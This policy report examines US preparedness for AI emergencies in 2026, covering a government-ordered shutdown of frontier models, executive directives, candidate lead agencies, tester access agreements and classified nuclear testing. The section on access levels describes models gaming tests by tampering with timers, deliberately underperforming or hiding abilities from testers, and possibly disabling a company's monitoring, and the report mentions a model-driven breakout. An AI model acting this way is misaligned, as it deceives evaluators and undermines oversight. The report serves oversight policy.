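Anthropic carried out the shutdown less than five hours after the letter, because customers reach its models only through servers, where the company can cut off access centrally. This fits AI Futures Project's view that the US government can already make American companies pause with little preparation. The same order would have achieved little against a model whose weights were already public or stolen. The order also let Anthropic's American staff keep using both models inside the company, so it is no evidence that a government could improvise the fifth or sixth rung.

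The order was far less precise than it needed to be. Companies and allied governments that were using Mythos to find security holes in critical systems lost access overnight, along with everyone else. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a French presidential candidate's warning that a country dependent on others' technology can be "unplugged overnight". The restriction on foreign employees may also have slowed the repair by keeping some of Anthropic's engineers away from the model they had to fix.

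Only part of this imprecision came from a lack of capacity. The government already had a list of 111 approved organizations, so Lutnick could have exempted them on June 12, much as he exempted a list on June 26. He probably didn't have time to think of it, and a playbook with a standard exemption clause would have helped. Fable was harder to restrict precisely. No one had set up citizenship checks for a mass-market product, and Lutnick was using a law about foreigners to deal with a problem that had little to do with nationality, since an American criminal could misuse the bypass as easily as a foreign one.

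The assessment before the order looks like the clearest failure of preparation. The most useful check was whether other models could also do what Amazon had reported. Anthropic had done a first version of this check by the night of June 12, and a few government testers with Amazon's report and access to competing models could perhaps have done it in a day. When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this work belongs to CAISI, which leaves open whether CAISI examined Amazon's finding before Lutnick signed. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, complained to Politico that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts" (PYMNTS). That is slightly overstated, because the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. It had some expertise, but apparently no procedure for getting an expert's answer to the decision-maker within a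 day.

Officials also had no plan ready for ending the restrictions. Lutnick's order applied "until further notice", without conditions for lifting it, and no developer could meet the reported first demand. The two sides then had to negotiate a standard while the models were offline. Drafting restart conditions in advance would have taken the government very little effort and might have saved a good part of the 18 days.

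Someone who favors improvisation can fairly argue that the outcome was tolerable. The government got a safer Fable and four useful commitments for less than three weeks of disruption. It also learned quickly. With GPT-5.6, officials acted before the launch, let a group of trusted partners keep access, and cleared the model for general release in 12 days. If a crude halt causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, a government can prepare less for this level of response than the argument for advance capacity suggests. But the officials who improvised relied on things that already existed, including the "is informed" letter, CAISI, and CAISI's working relationship with Anthropic.

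The order also weakens the lower rungs. In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), Leicht and Phillips-Robins warn that a developer that finds a dangerous biological ability in its next model might now hesitate to tell the government. Routine questions to developers, the first rung, are of little use if an honest answer can lead to a shutdown the same evening.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins also consider Mythos an easy case in some ways. Maintainers of important software could use the model privately to find and fix flaws, so a few weeks' head start might have been enough. Biodefenses take much longer to build. If a model helped people make biological weapons, a government would still have most of its defenses left to build after an 18-day halt.

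## Who leads in an AI emergency: the US directives of June 2026

In June 2026, the warning about Fable 5 reached the Treasury Secretary because of a phone call on another subject, and the Commerce Secretary signed the order that took the model offline. No rule made either man responsible for AI emergencies. President Trump had signed two directives on AI security in the ten days before the warning. The directives divide work among many agencies but put no one in charge of a response.

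### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which is mostly about hacking. It requires agencies to strengthen their own cyber defenses, Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Section 3 deals with the most capable models.

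Under that section, Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack. A model that scores above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA director decides which models qualify. He has to consult CISA, the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, but he doesn't need their agreement. Developers may never see the assessment. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* reports an objection from Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, that developers can decline the program but not the "covered frontier model" label.

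The label carries no duties. A developer that chooses to take part can ask whether a model still in development qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help choose those partners. In May, Trump rejected an earlier draft of the order that had a 90-day period, hours before a planned signing ceremony. David Sacks, who reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying releases. Thirty days may be enough for a team that already has its people, clearances and equipment, but the government could get less.

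The order counts these days back from a release. If a company keeps a model to itself and uses it to build the next one, the count never begins, and officials would see the model only if the company chose to show it to them. This is the most important case for automated AI research. The benchmark has a related weakness, because it measures only hacking. A model that is good at AI research will probably be good at hacking too, since both depend on writing and understanding code, so the NSA may well designate the right models. But its tests would not measure how much a model was speeding up research, which officials would need to know to choose a rung.

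Section 3 also states that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for new models. Officials therefore can't use section 3 as the legal basis for such a requirement, but they keep their powers under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

### NSPM-11

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, is meant to speed up the use of AI in the military and the intelligence agencies. Under the memorandum, these agencies should quickly adopt the best commercial models, adapt them to their own needs, make sure they are reliable and controllable, and hold commanders responsible for their use. Most of the tasks, which include a plan for secure computing facilities and a reserve of outside experts, were due in September or October.

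The table shows how the two directives divide the work among the main agencies and officials.

| Agency or official | Executive Order 14409 | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Sets up the clearinghouse; helps design the benchmark and the voluntary framework | Advises on a strategy for AI risk |
| NSA | Helps design the benchmark and framework; its director designates covered models | Helps companies protect their models; helps write test methods and security rules for national security systems |
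| Homeland Security, including CISA | Directs the cyber defense of civilian agencies; helps design the benchmark and framework | Advises on the risk strategy and the expert reserve |
| National Cyber Director | Advises on most of the cyber tasks | Reviews the risk strategy and test methods before publication |
| NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI | Advises on the benchmark and framework | None |
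| Energy | None | Helps plan computing facilities and protect companies' models; applies AI to national security |
| Director of National Intelligence | None | Studies foreign AI; helps write the risk strategy and test methods |

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly of the NSA, assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz saw more continuity than change from the Biden memorandum that NSPM-11 replaced. Nguyen described a larger shift in testing. Biden had routed tests of frontier models through NIST, a civilian body, while the Trump administration is building up testing inside the national security agencies.

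NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", but its public text never uses the term again. The definition covers preparing for, detecting and recovering from cases in which a malfunction or an attack causes an AI system to perform worse than it should, or to lose or leak data. A model that was working well and speeding up its developer's research tenfold would fall outside this definition. The term may be left over from an earlier draft, or it may matter in the memorandum's classified annex, which was due by early September and could contain response procedures.

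Another provision could slow a response. The national security agencies must ensure that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. The obvious motive is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. But a developer that finds something dangerous in a model may want to change or withdraw it within hours. If the military relies on that model, the government would have to approve first, and the public text doesn't specify who can give that approval.

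The NSA director comes closest to being in charge under either directive, but under the order his decision about a model results only in voluntary access. Even the routine work has no clear lead. The order assigns the clearinghouse to Treasury, but when the White House launched it as Gold Eagle on July 14, the administration did not specify which agency would run it day to day (SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026)). Funding is also uncertain, because the order relies on existing budgets and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027.

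Neither directive was meant as an emergency plan. A president can settle the question of authority on the day by putting someone in charge, but that person would still have to spend some of the warning time finding out who can test the model, which law allows the government to restrict it and whom to call at the company.

### The secret framework

On August 3, an official said the voluntary framework required by the order was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

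Officials met leading technology companies the next day. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the framework would not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The administration wants American open models to compete with cheap Chinese models from companies such as DeepSeek. On the day of the meeting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference that he wanted the whole world to prefer American open models (Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*). He also argued that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours and that a flexible exchange between government and companies would work better.

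The exemption makes commercial sense, but for emergency planning, open models need testing before release more than closed ones do. No one can recall published weights, so testing an open model can lead to an effective restriction only if it happens before release. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models.

The NSA wants wider access to models than the framework provides. "We want access to all the models," its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*. He didn't say whether any developer had given the agency an unreleased model. "Access" could mean anything from ordinary use through a company's servers to security tests on a classified network.

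Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. It also wanted to know which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) argued that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could use them, without oversight from Congress or the public. Semafor reported that more than two dozen organizations from the left and right also asked for the framework to be published later in September. They warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

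The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). On October 30 it refused to release any of the 30 records (60 pages) covered by a narrower version of the request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Officials argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security and that some of the records drew on companies' confidential customer lists.

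The government did have to list what it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarized the list:

- The framework is seven pages long and dated July 31.
- The only record about its legal authority is a draft executive order from May.
- The other 28 records, mostly emails, tell AI companies which trusted partners may have early access to a model. The first dates from June 25, so officials were approving partners five weeks before they finished the framework for doing so.

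Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal by early November, and the framework apparently remained secret in early December.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the benchmark could train a model to score just below the threshold. Neil Chilson, also of the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the program works. The same distinction applies to emergencies. The framework or the classified annex may name someone to lead a response, although seven pages leave little room for a procedure. But a hospital, a state governor or an allied government can't call the lead without knowing who it is. Conner also considers it an open question whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

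### Presidential Policy Directive 41

For cyberattacks, the United States settled the question of leadership ten years ago. President Obama issued Presidential Policy Directive 41 (PPD-41) in July 2016, after several large breaches, including the theft of records on more than 21 million people from the government's own personnel office. It does not appoint a single commander. It gives each of three tasks a lead:

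- **Investigation:** The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, collects evidence, identifies the attackers and tries to disrupt them.
- **Help for victims:** The Department of Homeland Security, now through CISA, helps the organizations under attack to protect their systems and recover, and warns others at risk.
- **Intelligence:** The Office of the Director of National Intelligence assembles what the intelligence agencies know about the threat.

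For a significant incident, such as one likely to harm national security, the economy or public safety, the agencies form a Unified Coordination Group to coordinate their work. A separate group under the National Security Council handles policy. Each agency in the coordination group keeps its own legal powers. The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence formed a coordination group in December 2020, with support from the NSA, after Russian hackers entered federal networks through SolarWinds software.

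PPD-41 has no expiry date. Neither June directive mentions it, and the only earlier directive that NSPM-11 rescinds is Biden's AI memorandum, so PPD-41 is presumably still in force. But it is partly out of date. The office of the National Cyber Director did not exist when it was issued in 2016. CISA has since shrunk, and in August 2025 the intelligence director announced plans to wind down the center through which her office was supposed to carry out its role.

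The directive would partly fit an incident like the July 2026 breakout of OpenAI's models. The FBI could trace what happened and CISA could help the victims. But PPD-41 generally lets the affected organization decide whether to tell the public and other companies, which is reasonable for a hospital attacked by criminals but much less so for a developer whose own model carried out the attack.

A dangerous speedup in AI research would not fit PPD-41 at all, because the directive defines a cyber incident as an event on or through a computer network that endangers computers, networks or the information on them. In the tenfold speedup that Wasil and colleagues imagined, no one has broken into anything when officials first need to act, and there is no victim to help. None of the three leads would be responsible for judging whether the model was dangerous or for restricting it.

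Its basic design is still worth copying, because each agency knows its job before an incident. A version for AI would need to add two tasks, testing the model and containing it, and allow the response to start before there is a victim. It would also need one official to settle disagreements. The FBI can investigate while CISA repairs networks, even if the two disagree about what matters most, but agencies that disagree about whether to stop a training run can't both act on their views.

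### The candidates for lead agency

| Candidate | Skill | Authority over developers | Independence | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests models for hacking and biological risks; very small | None; relies on voluntary agreements | Civilian, but increasingly close to the White House | Has stopped publishing its research |
| NSA | Among the government's best in hacking and computer security | Can label a model but not restrict it | Part of the Defense Department; wants the models for its own work | Very low |
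| Energy | Nuclear, chemical and biological expertise; supercomputers and classified sites | None under the June directives | Independent operators run the laboratories, but for the department | Mixed; much weapons work is secret |
| Homeland Security | Cyber defense and links to critical industries | CISA's binding orders reach only civilian agencies | Ordinary department under the president | Fairly high; CISA publishes much of its guidance |
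| A White House office | Small staff; depends on other agencies | Can speak for the president and coordinate agencies | Lowest | Low, as the framework shows |

CAISI has the widest support outside the government. OpenAI and others in the industry publicly argued for keeping evaluations at CAISI, according to Horizon, and OpenAI wanted a civilian agency rather than the NSA to run them. Companies already have agreements with CAISI, and they may also like that it can't punish them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger oversight, proposed in May that CAISI develop the tests and that companies be required to pass them to get federal contracts (*Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026)). On June 25, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish CAISI in law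 (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). If passed, the bill would make CAISI harder to abolish or sideline.

The center has since become a weaker candidate. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026)). The White House had also recently asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). Reporting directly to the White House could close the gap between testers and decision-makers that showed in June. But informal reporting makes it easier for White House officials to pressure testers into softening an unwelcome result, and outsiders can't check results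 that the center doesn't publish.

The NSA's main backer is the White House, whose order gave the agency the decision on covered models. The NSA has the strongest case to lead when the danger is hacking, and it can compare a model's abilities with secret knowledge of foreign hackers and of weaknesses in American networks. But it has a conflict of interest and should not decide alone whether to order a shutdown, because it would lose a valuable tool. Parts of the agency lost access to Mythos 5 during the June dispute. By August it was using versions of Mythos, reportedly to test military defenses and to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

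The Energy Department's claim to lead depends on the kind of emergency. In mid-2025, when CAISI's future was also in doubt, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios named the department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies as possible places to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Horizon also considers the department's laboratories a plausible place for some of CAISI's work. The laboratories have large scientific staffs and were the first to run frontier models in classified settings. But neither directive gives the department any authority over developers. Homeland Security has the most useful contacts if an AI system attacks hospitals or power companies, because CISA coordinates security guidance for 16 critical sectors, but it has little to offer if the danger is still inside a developer's data center.

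Only the White House can readily coordinate all these agencies and the Commerce Department, which used its export powers in June, and that is a strong reason for it to make the final decision. Wasil and colleagues proposed a White House preparedness office in 2024, and Congress could give such an office permanent staff. The National Cyber Director's office has only a few dozen people and had lost some of its AI staff by June. Informal leadership is even less reliable. Treasury became prominent in AI security within a few months, largely through Secretary Scott Bessent, and its role could shrink as quickly if he left.

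The best arrangement would probably separate the decision from the technical assessment. A named White House official, with a deputy, would decide whether to restrict a model. CAISI would lead the assessment, with the NSA and the Energy laboratories contributing where they know more, and would send its findings to that official in writing within a fixed time. A public version would follow. This would cost little compared with building laboratories, but it would work only if CAISI had more staff and a permanent leader who could deliver bad news.

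The administration may already be moving toward a White House lead. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and Jay Clayton to urge a comprehensive approach to AI safety and cyber threats (Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*). They addressed Clayton as both Director of National Intelligence and chair of a White House Task Force for Super Intelligence. Clayton's title makes him a natural candidate to lead in an emergency, but chairing a task force does not by itself give him the power to overrule the Commerce Secretary or the NSA director.

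## Access agreements between US testers and AI developers

Leaders responding to an AI emergency will need someone to test the model involved, and US testers get access to models mainly through voluntary agreements with developers. CAISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, announced the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They covered joint safety assessments and research into reducing risks, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. MeriTalk reported that CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced three more agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

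Most public information about the agreements' terms comes from a short NIST statement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can evaluate models before and after release. Developers frequently give it versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements support testing in classified environments. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased.

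That is about two evaluations a month since the first agreements, enough to keep a team in practice. NIST gave no breakdown, so an evaluation could mean anything from an afternoon of standard tests to weeks of work.

Experts from other agencies can join the evaluations. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which CAISI convenes. This makes sense for a small center, which can't employ a specialist in every kind of weapon. But the public terms don't cover how quickly CAISI could call in these experts, or whether their agencies would have to release them in an emergency.

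Within a week, the Commerce Department removed its announcement of the three new agreements from its website without explanation (Rozen, 2026, *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*). Nothing suggests that the agreements themselves lapsed.

The Commerce Secretary made CAISI the industry's main point of contact for testing, but its leadership has been less stable than its agreements. In April, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was reportedly pushed out as director after four days (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within a few months. By November, the head of NIST was also serving as CAISI's acting director, according to ABC News.

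### What each level of access reveals

Wasil and colleagues imagined an emergency in which a new model speeds up its developer's research tenfold. What testers can learn about such a speedup depends on how much the developer lets them see.

Testers who have only the public interface can do only what any customer can. They might give the model a small training program, ask it to make the program run faster, and compare the result with what human engineers achieve in the same time. This gives a minimum for the model's ability, which may be higher, partly because safeguards can interfere with the test. Fable 5 passes some blocked requests to an older model, so a careless tester could measure the wrong model.

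The next level of access is an interface without safeguards. The developer switches off the classifiers and supplies a version of the model not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Testers need this to measure hacking or biological skills. It is less useful for testing whether a model can automate AI research, because models seldom refuse ordinary work such as making a training run more efficient. It is more useful for related questions, such as whether the model could disable a company's monitoring if told to.

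Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. The full reasoning helps testers tell a real solution from a trick, such as tampering with the timer to make a program appear faster. It may also reveal that the model suspects it is being tested or is deliberately doing badly. A model that hid its research ability could defeat the first two levels. But the written reasoning is not a complete record of how a model reaches its answer, so innocent-looking reasoning is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

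Testers who hold a model's weights can run it on their own computers. They can see all its written reasoning, and the developer doesn't see their questions, which may be secret. They can also study the model's internal activity and train it further on research tasks to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. If the developer stops cooperating, they can keep testing. However, the government needs enough chips to run the model, and every extra copy of the weights is another target for thieves.

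All of this measures what the model can do in a test. How much the model speeds up a company's research also depends on how many copies the company runs, how much computing power they get for experiments and how often people have to step in. Testers can learn this only from the company's internal research models and logs. The logs could show which experiments the models proposed and ran, and how much computing power the company needed to reach a given level of performance before and after it began using the models. Without such records, testers would struggle to distinguish a tenfold speedup from a twofold one.

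METR's employee-like access at Anthropic comes closest to this level. CAISI has tested unreleased models, but the public terms of its agreements do not mention research logs. A government worried about automated research should probably ask for the logs before the model weights, because the logs are more informative about such research and a thief who stole them could not run the model.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the agencies left out

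In April 2026, Anthropic gave more than 40 companies and organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. It withheld the model from the public because of the model's hacking abilities, as it later did with Mythos 5. According to Axios, by April 21 the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it, but CISA had no access. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what the model could do.

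The White House and the Treasury were both negotiating for access to Mythos. A week later, only "a patchwork of agencies" had the model, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), and OpenAI was using the confusion to offer governments a rival model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Agency technology chiefs heard so little from the National Cyber Director's office that some asked companies about Mythos instead (Washington Technology's *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access* (2026)).

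CISA got full access only in June, about two months after the first organizations. An official told Defense One that even then, the National Cyber Director's office had not set clear parameters for using the model.

Several things may have contributed to the delay. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon and had good reason to limit how many people could use a dangerous model, and CISA was short of staff. In May, a source told Axios that the agency lacked both resources and leadership (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). But caution about spreading the model hardly explains why CISA, the main civilian cyber defense agency, lacked access when dozens of private organizations had it.

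Two months would use up the eight-week warning in the earlier example, and in this case the model already existed and other agencies were running it. CAISI had a standing agreement and was among the first to get the model. The agreement probably helped, although the NSA also got early access, on terms that are not public.

CAISI wanted to measure the model, while CISA needed to use it to find weaknesses in the networks CISA defends. An agreement limited to testing would not have met that need. A single agreement covering every agency with a defensive role would save each from negotiating separately while the threat grows.

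### The halt to CAISI's publications

On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out Executive Order 14409. CAISI was expected to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. According to Gizmodo's summary of the report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the instruction came as concern grew about advanced models being used in cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

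Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked Cairncross and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios on June 26 to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter (Office of Sen. Budd, 2026), he argued that published findings help outside researchers. He also pointed to CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which help American businesses avoid unsafe products.

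His request seems to have had little effect, since ABC News still reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. The halt was not total, however:

- In August, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained that CAISI had stopped publishing information on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna (2026)). His complaint suggests that it was still publishing other findings about them.
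- In October, the company Scale published a test of chemistry risks that it had developed in partnership with the center (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).
- On November 24, the center asked for public comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

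CAISI publishes some work on methods, but its results for particular American models stay secret. Some secrecy may help it get access, because a developer will show more to testers who don't publish its weaknesses. But if the government restricts a model because of a CAISI finding, outsiders will have few earlier findings to help them judge whether the center is reliable. Publishing most results after the developer has fixed the problem would protect the sensitive details and still build a public record.

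### Terms for an emergency

The existing agreements may contain emergency provisions, but their public terms do not mention any. NIST says only that the agreements are flexible enough to allow a rapid response to advances in AI. The table lists provisions that an emergency agreement could add, with illustrative deadlines.

| Term | Possible wording | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Contact at all hours | Each side names a duty officer and two deputies with power to request or grant access | A warning that reaches the right official only by chance, as in June |
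| Deadline in hours | Interface without safeguards within 4 hours, full reasoning within 12, research logs within 24 | Cooperation that is sincere but takes weeks |
| Internal models | Every model the company runs, including those it never plans to release | The most advanced model falling outside the agreement |
| Indemnity | The government pays for specified losses that its testers cause, up to a limit | Lawyers holding up access while they work out who is liable |
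| Confidentiality | Testers may share findings with listed agencies, but not with competitors or the public | Trade secrets leaking, or a warning that never leaves CAISI |
| Continued access in a dispute | Safety testing goes on for 90 days after either side ends the agreement | Losing access when relations are at their worst |

A four-hour deadline is realistic only if the testers' accounts, secure connections and permissions already exist. Both sides could check this with little effort by opening the connection without notice a few times a year. Research logs are harder to provide in time, because someone at the company must know where they are and be able to explain them. The agreement should therefore require a researcher to be on call as well as a manager.

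Congress may need to authorize any indemnity for developers, because the Antideficiency Act generally bars federal agencies from promising to cover unlimited future losses without its approval. If testers leaked a frontier model's weights, the losses could run to billions of dollars, far more than CAISI could pay. An indemnity with a modest cap would be easier to arrange, but it would reassure developers only about small accidents. The difficulty of covering large losses is another reason for testers to start with logs and remote access, and to ask for weights only when they need them.

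Confidentiality cannot stop a developer from fearing that reporting a danger will lead to a shutdown. The government could hardly promise to ignore what its testers find, but it could promise to show the company the evidence and give it a few hours to respond before issuing an order, unless even that delay would be dangerous. In June, such a promise would have let Anthropic show officials that other models could do what Amazon had reported.

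The dispute clause has to bind the government too, since the administration's own orders have cut some agencies off from Anthropic's models. An emergency agreement should exempt safety testing from such orders. The military's Cyber Command is protecting itself by building systems that can switch between companies' models. This works for an agency that just needs a capable model, but testers who have to examine a dangerous Anthropic model can't use one from OpenAI instead.

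### Voluntary agreements or a legal duty

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, introduced a bill on July 21 that would make access mandatory. His *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* would require developers to give a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run them, to the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center at least 21 days before putting it on the market. The executive order allows up to 30 days, but only for companies that agree to take part.

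The bill would not let the government block a release. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that developers would need no approval and would not have to fix what the testers found. The NSA would offer voluntary security guidance. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board at NIST, with members from CISA, the NSA, the Treasury and outside government, would work out which abilities count as a serious risk. The NSA would also run a secure test site where companies that operate critical infrastructure could try a model against their own systems before the model is released.

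A developer that broke the access rule would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, which a leading AI company could afford. The developer would also have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over before the Attorney General could begin enforcement. Withdrawal might work for a model on the company's own servers, but not for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

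Like the executive order, the bill leaves a gap on automated AI research because its access rule doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. The bill would secure access to the weights of released models but not to the research logs, which matter more for judging a speedup in AI research.

The bill has not become law, and PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists its status only as "Introduced". Another proposal, Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would provide for federal oversight of both the development and deployment of frontier models. That oversight could cover internal models, depending on the detailed duties.

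Voluntary agreements have advantages. CAISI got its agreements without waiting for Congress and renegotiated them when the administration's priorities changed. Developers have also given it versions of their models without safeguards, which Warner's access rule does not expressly require. Much of the value of access comes from engineers willing to explain a strange result, and a company that hands over a model under threat of a fine may explain as little as it can.

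But a voluntary agreement is least reliable when the developer disagrees with the government about the danger or has something to hide. It also doesn't cover companies that never sign, and it doesn't stop officials from imposing demands that no company agreed to, as they did in June. In August, Warner and four other Senate Democrats complained of unpredictable oversight and opaque standards (Office of Sen. Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026)). A law would define what companies owe the government and limit what officials could demand.

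The best solution is probably a short law backed by detailed agreements. The law would require a developer to give testers access to any model, released or not, once a defined trigger occurs, such as a large measured speedup in the developer's research. The developer would have to comply first and could challenge the demand in court afterward, because a court case could easily last longer than the warning time. The agreements would cover contacts, deadlines and technical arrangements, which engineers can revise much faster than Congress can amend a law. This power would be intrusive, so the government should have to state its evidence in writing and end its access when the emergency is over.

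Either route needs people to do the testing, but attempts in Congress to raise CAISI's small budget have stalled. A draft House bill would authorize $100 million, but it had little chance of passing this Congress, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, lawmakers tried to add more money to a separate bill that would establish CAISI in law, but a House procedural rule blocked them because the center's funding was capped at $20 million.

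## Classified facilities for testing frontier models

Some tests require officials to ask a model secret questions, so they need a secure place to do so as well as access to the model. CAISI's agreements with developers support testing in classified environments, which are buildings and computer networks approved for secret information. The best-documented case began in 2024, before any of those agreements, when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, started testing whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

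Such tests have to be secret mainly because the questions and correct answers contain weapons knowledge. To judge whether a model has described a nuclear bomb component correctly, someone must compare its reply with the real design, which the Atomic Energy Act generally makes secret even if a private person works it out. The choice of questions can also reveal information, because if testers keep returning to one step in a process, anyone who reads the log can guess that the step is hard.

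The test results are also sensitive, because a list of prompts that produced dangerous answers would help anyone seeking the same answers. But the list becomes much less useful once the developer fixes the weakness, while a weapon design stays dangerous for decades.

### The nuclear tests of Anthropic's models

Anthropic dates its formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024 in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a published report on the model's tests. NNSA staff began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet that April, which meant trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic prepared Claude for government use through its partnership with Amazon's cloud business, and believed that no frontier model had run in a top secret environment before. If the agreement was made in February and the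 first tests were in April, testing took about two months to start, even though NNSA already had weapons experts with security clearances. CISA later waited about as long for Claude Mythos Preview.

The US government began testing models before it put each department's role in writing. The Energy and Commerce departments did that in a five-year agreement signed in July and August 2024, the Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024). Energy leads tests for nuclear and radiological threats and also tests for chemical and biological ones. Commerce negotiates with companies for access on behalf of both departments and leads unclassified tests for a range of threats, including hacking and loss of control. Energy can brief Commerce staff on classified results if they have clearances and a need to know.

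The memorandum would be of limited use in an emergency. It creates no legal obligations and commits no money or staff, and either department can leave with 30 days' notice. If Commerce asks for time on Energy's supercomputers or classified cloud systems, Energy will make "its best effort within existing processes", but those processes may be too slow.

President Biden gave NNSA a firmer mandate in October 2024. His national security memorandum directed it to lead nuclear and radiological testing of frontier models for the whole government, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission*. President Trump's NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum in June 2026, and the public text of NSPM-11 does not reassign the task. The agreement between the departments rests on older laws, so it presumably remains in force until August 2029.

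Neither partner has published the test results. Anthropic runs no nuclear-risk tests of its own and receives only high-level metrics and guidance from NNSA, so it may have to fix a weakness without seeing the model's answers that revealed it. The partners addressed this with a classifier that detects worrying nuclear conversations. After a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish talk of weapons development from talk of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see.

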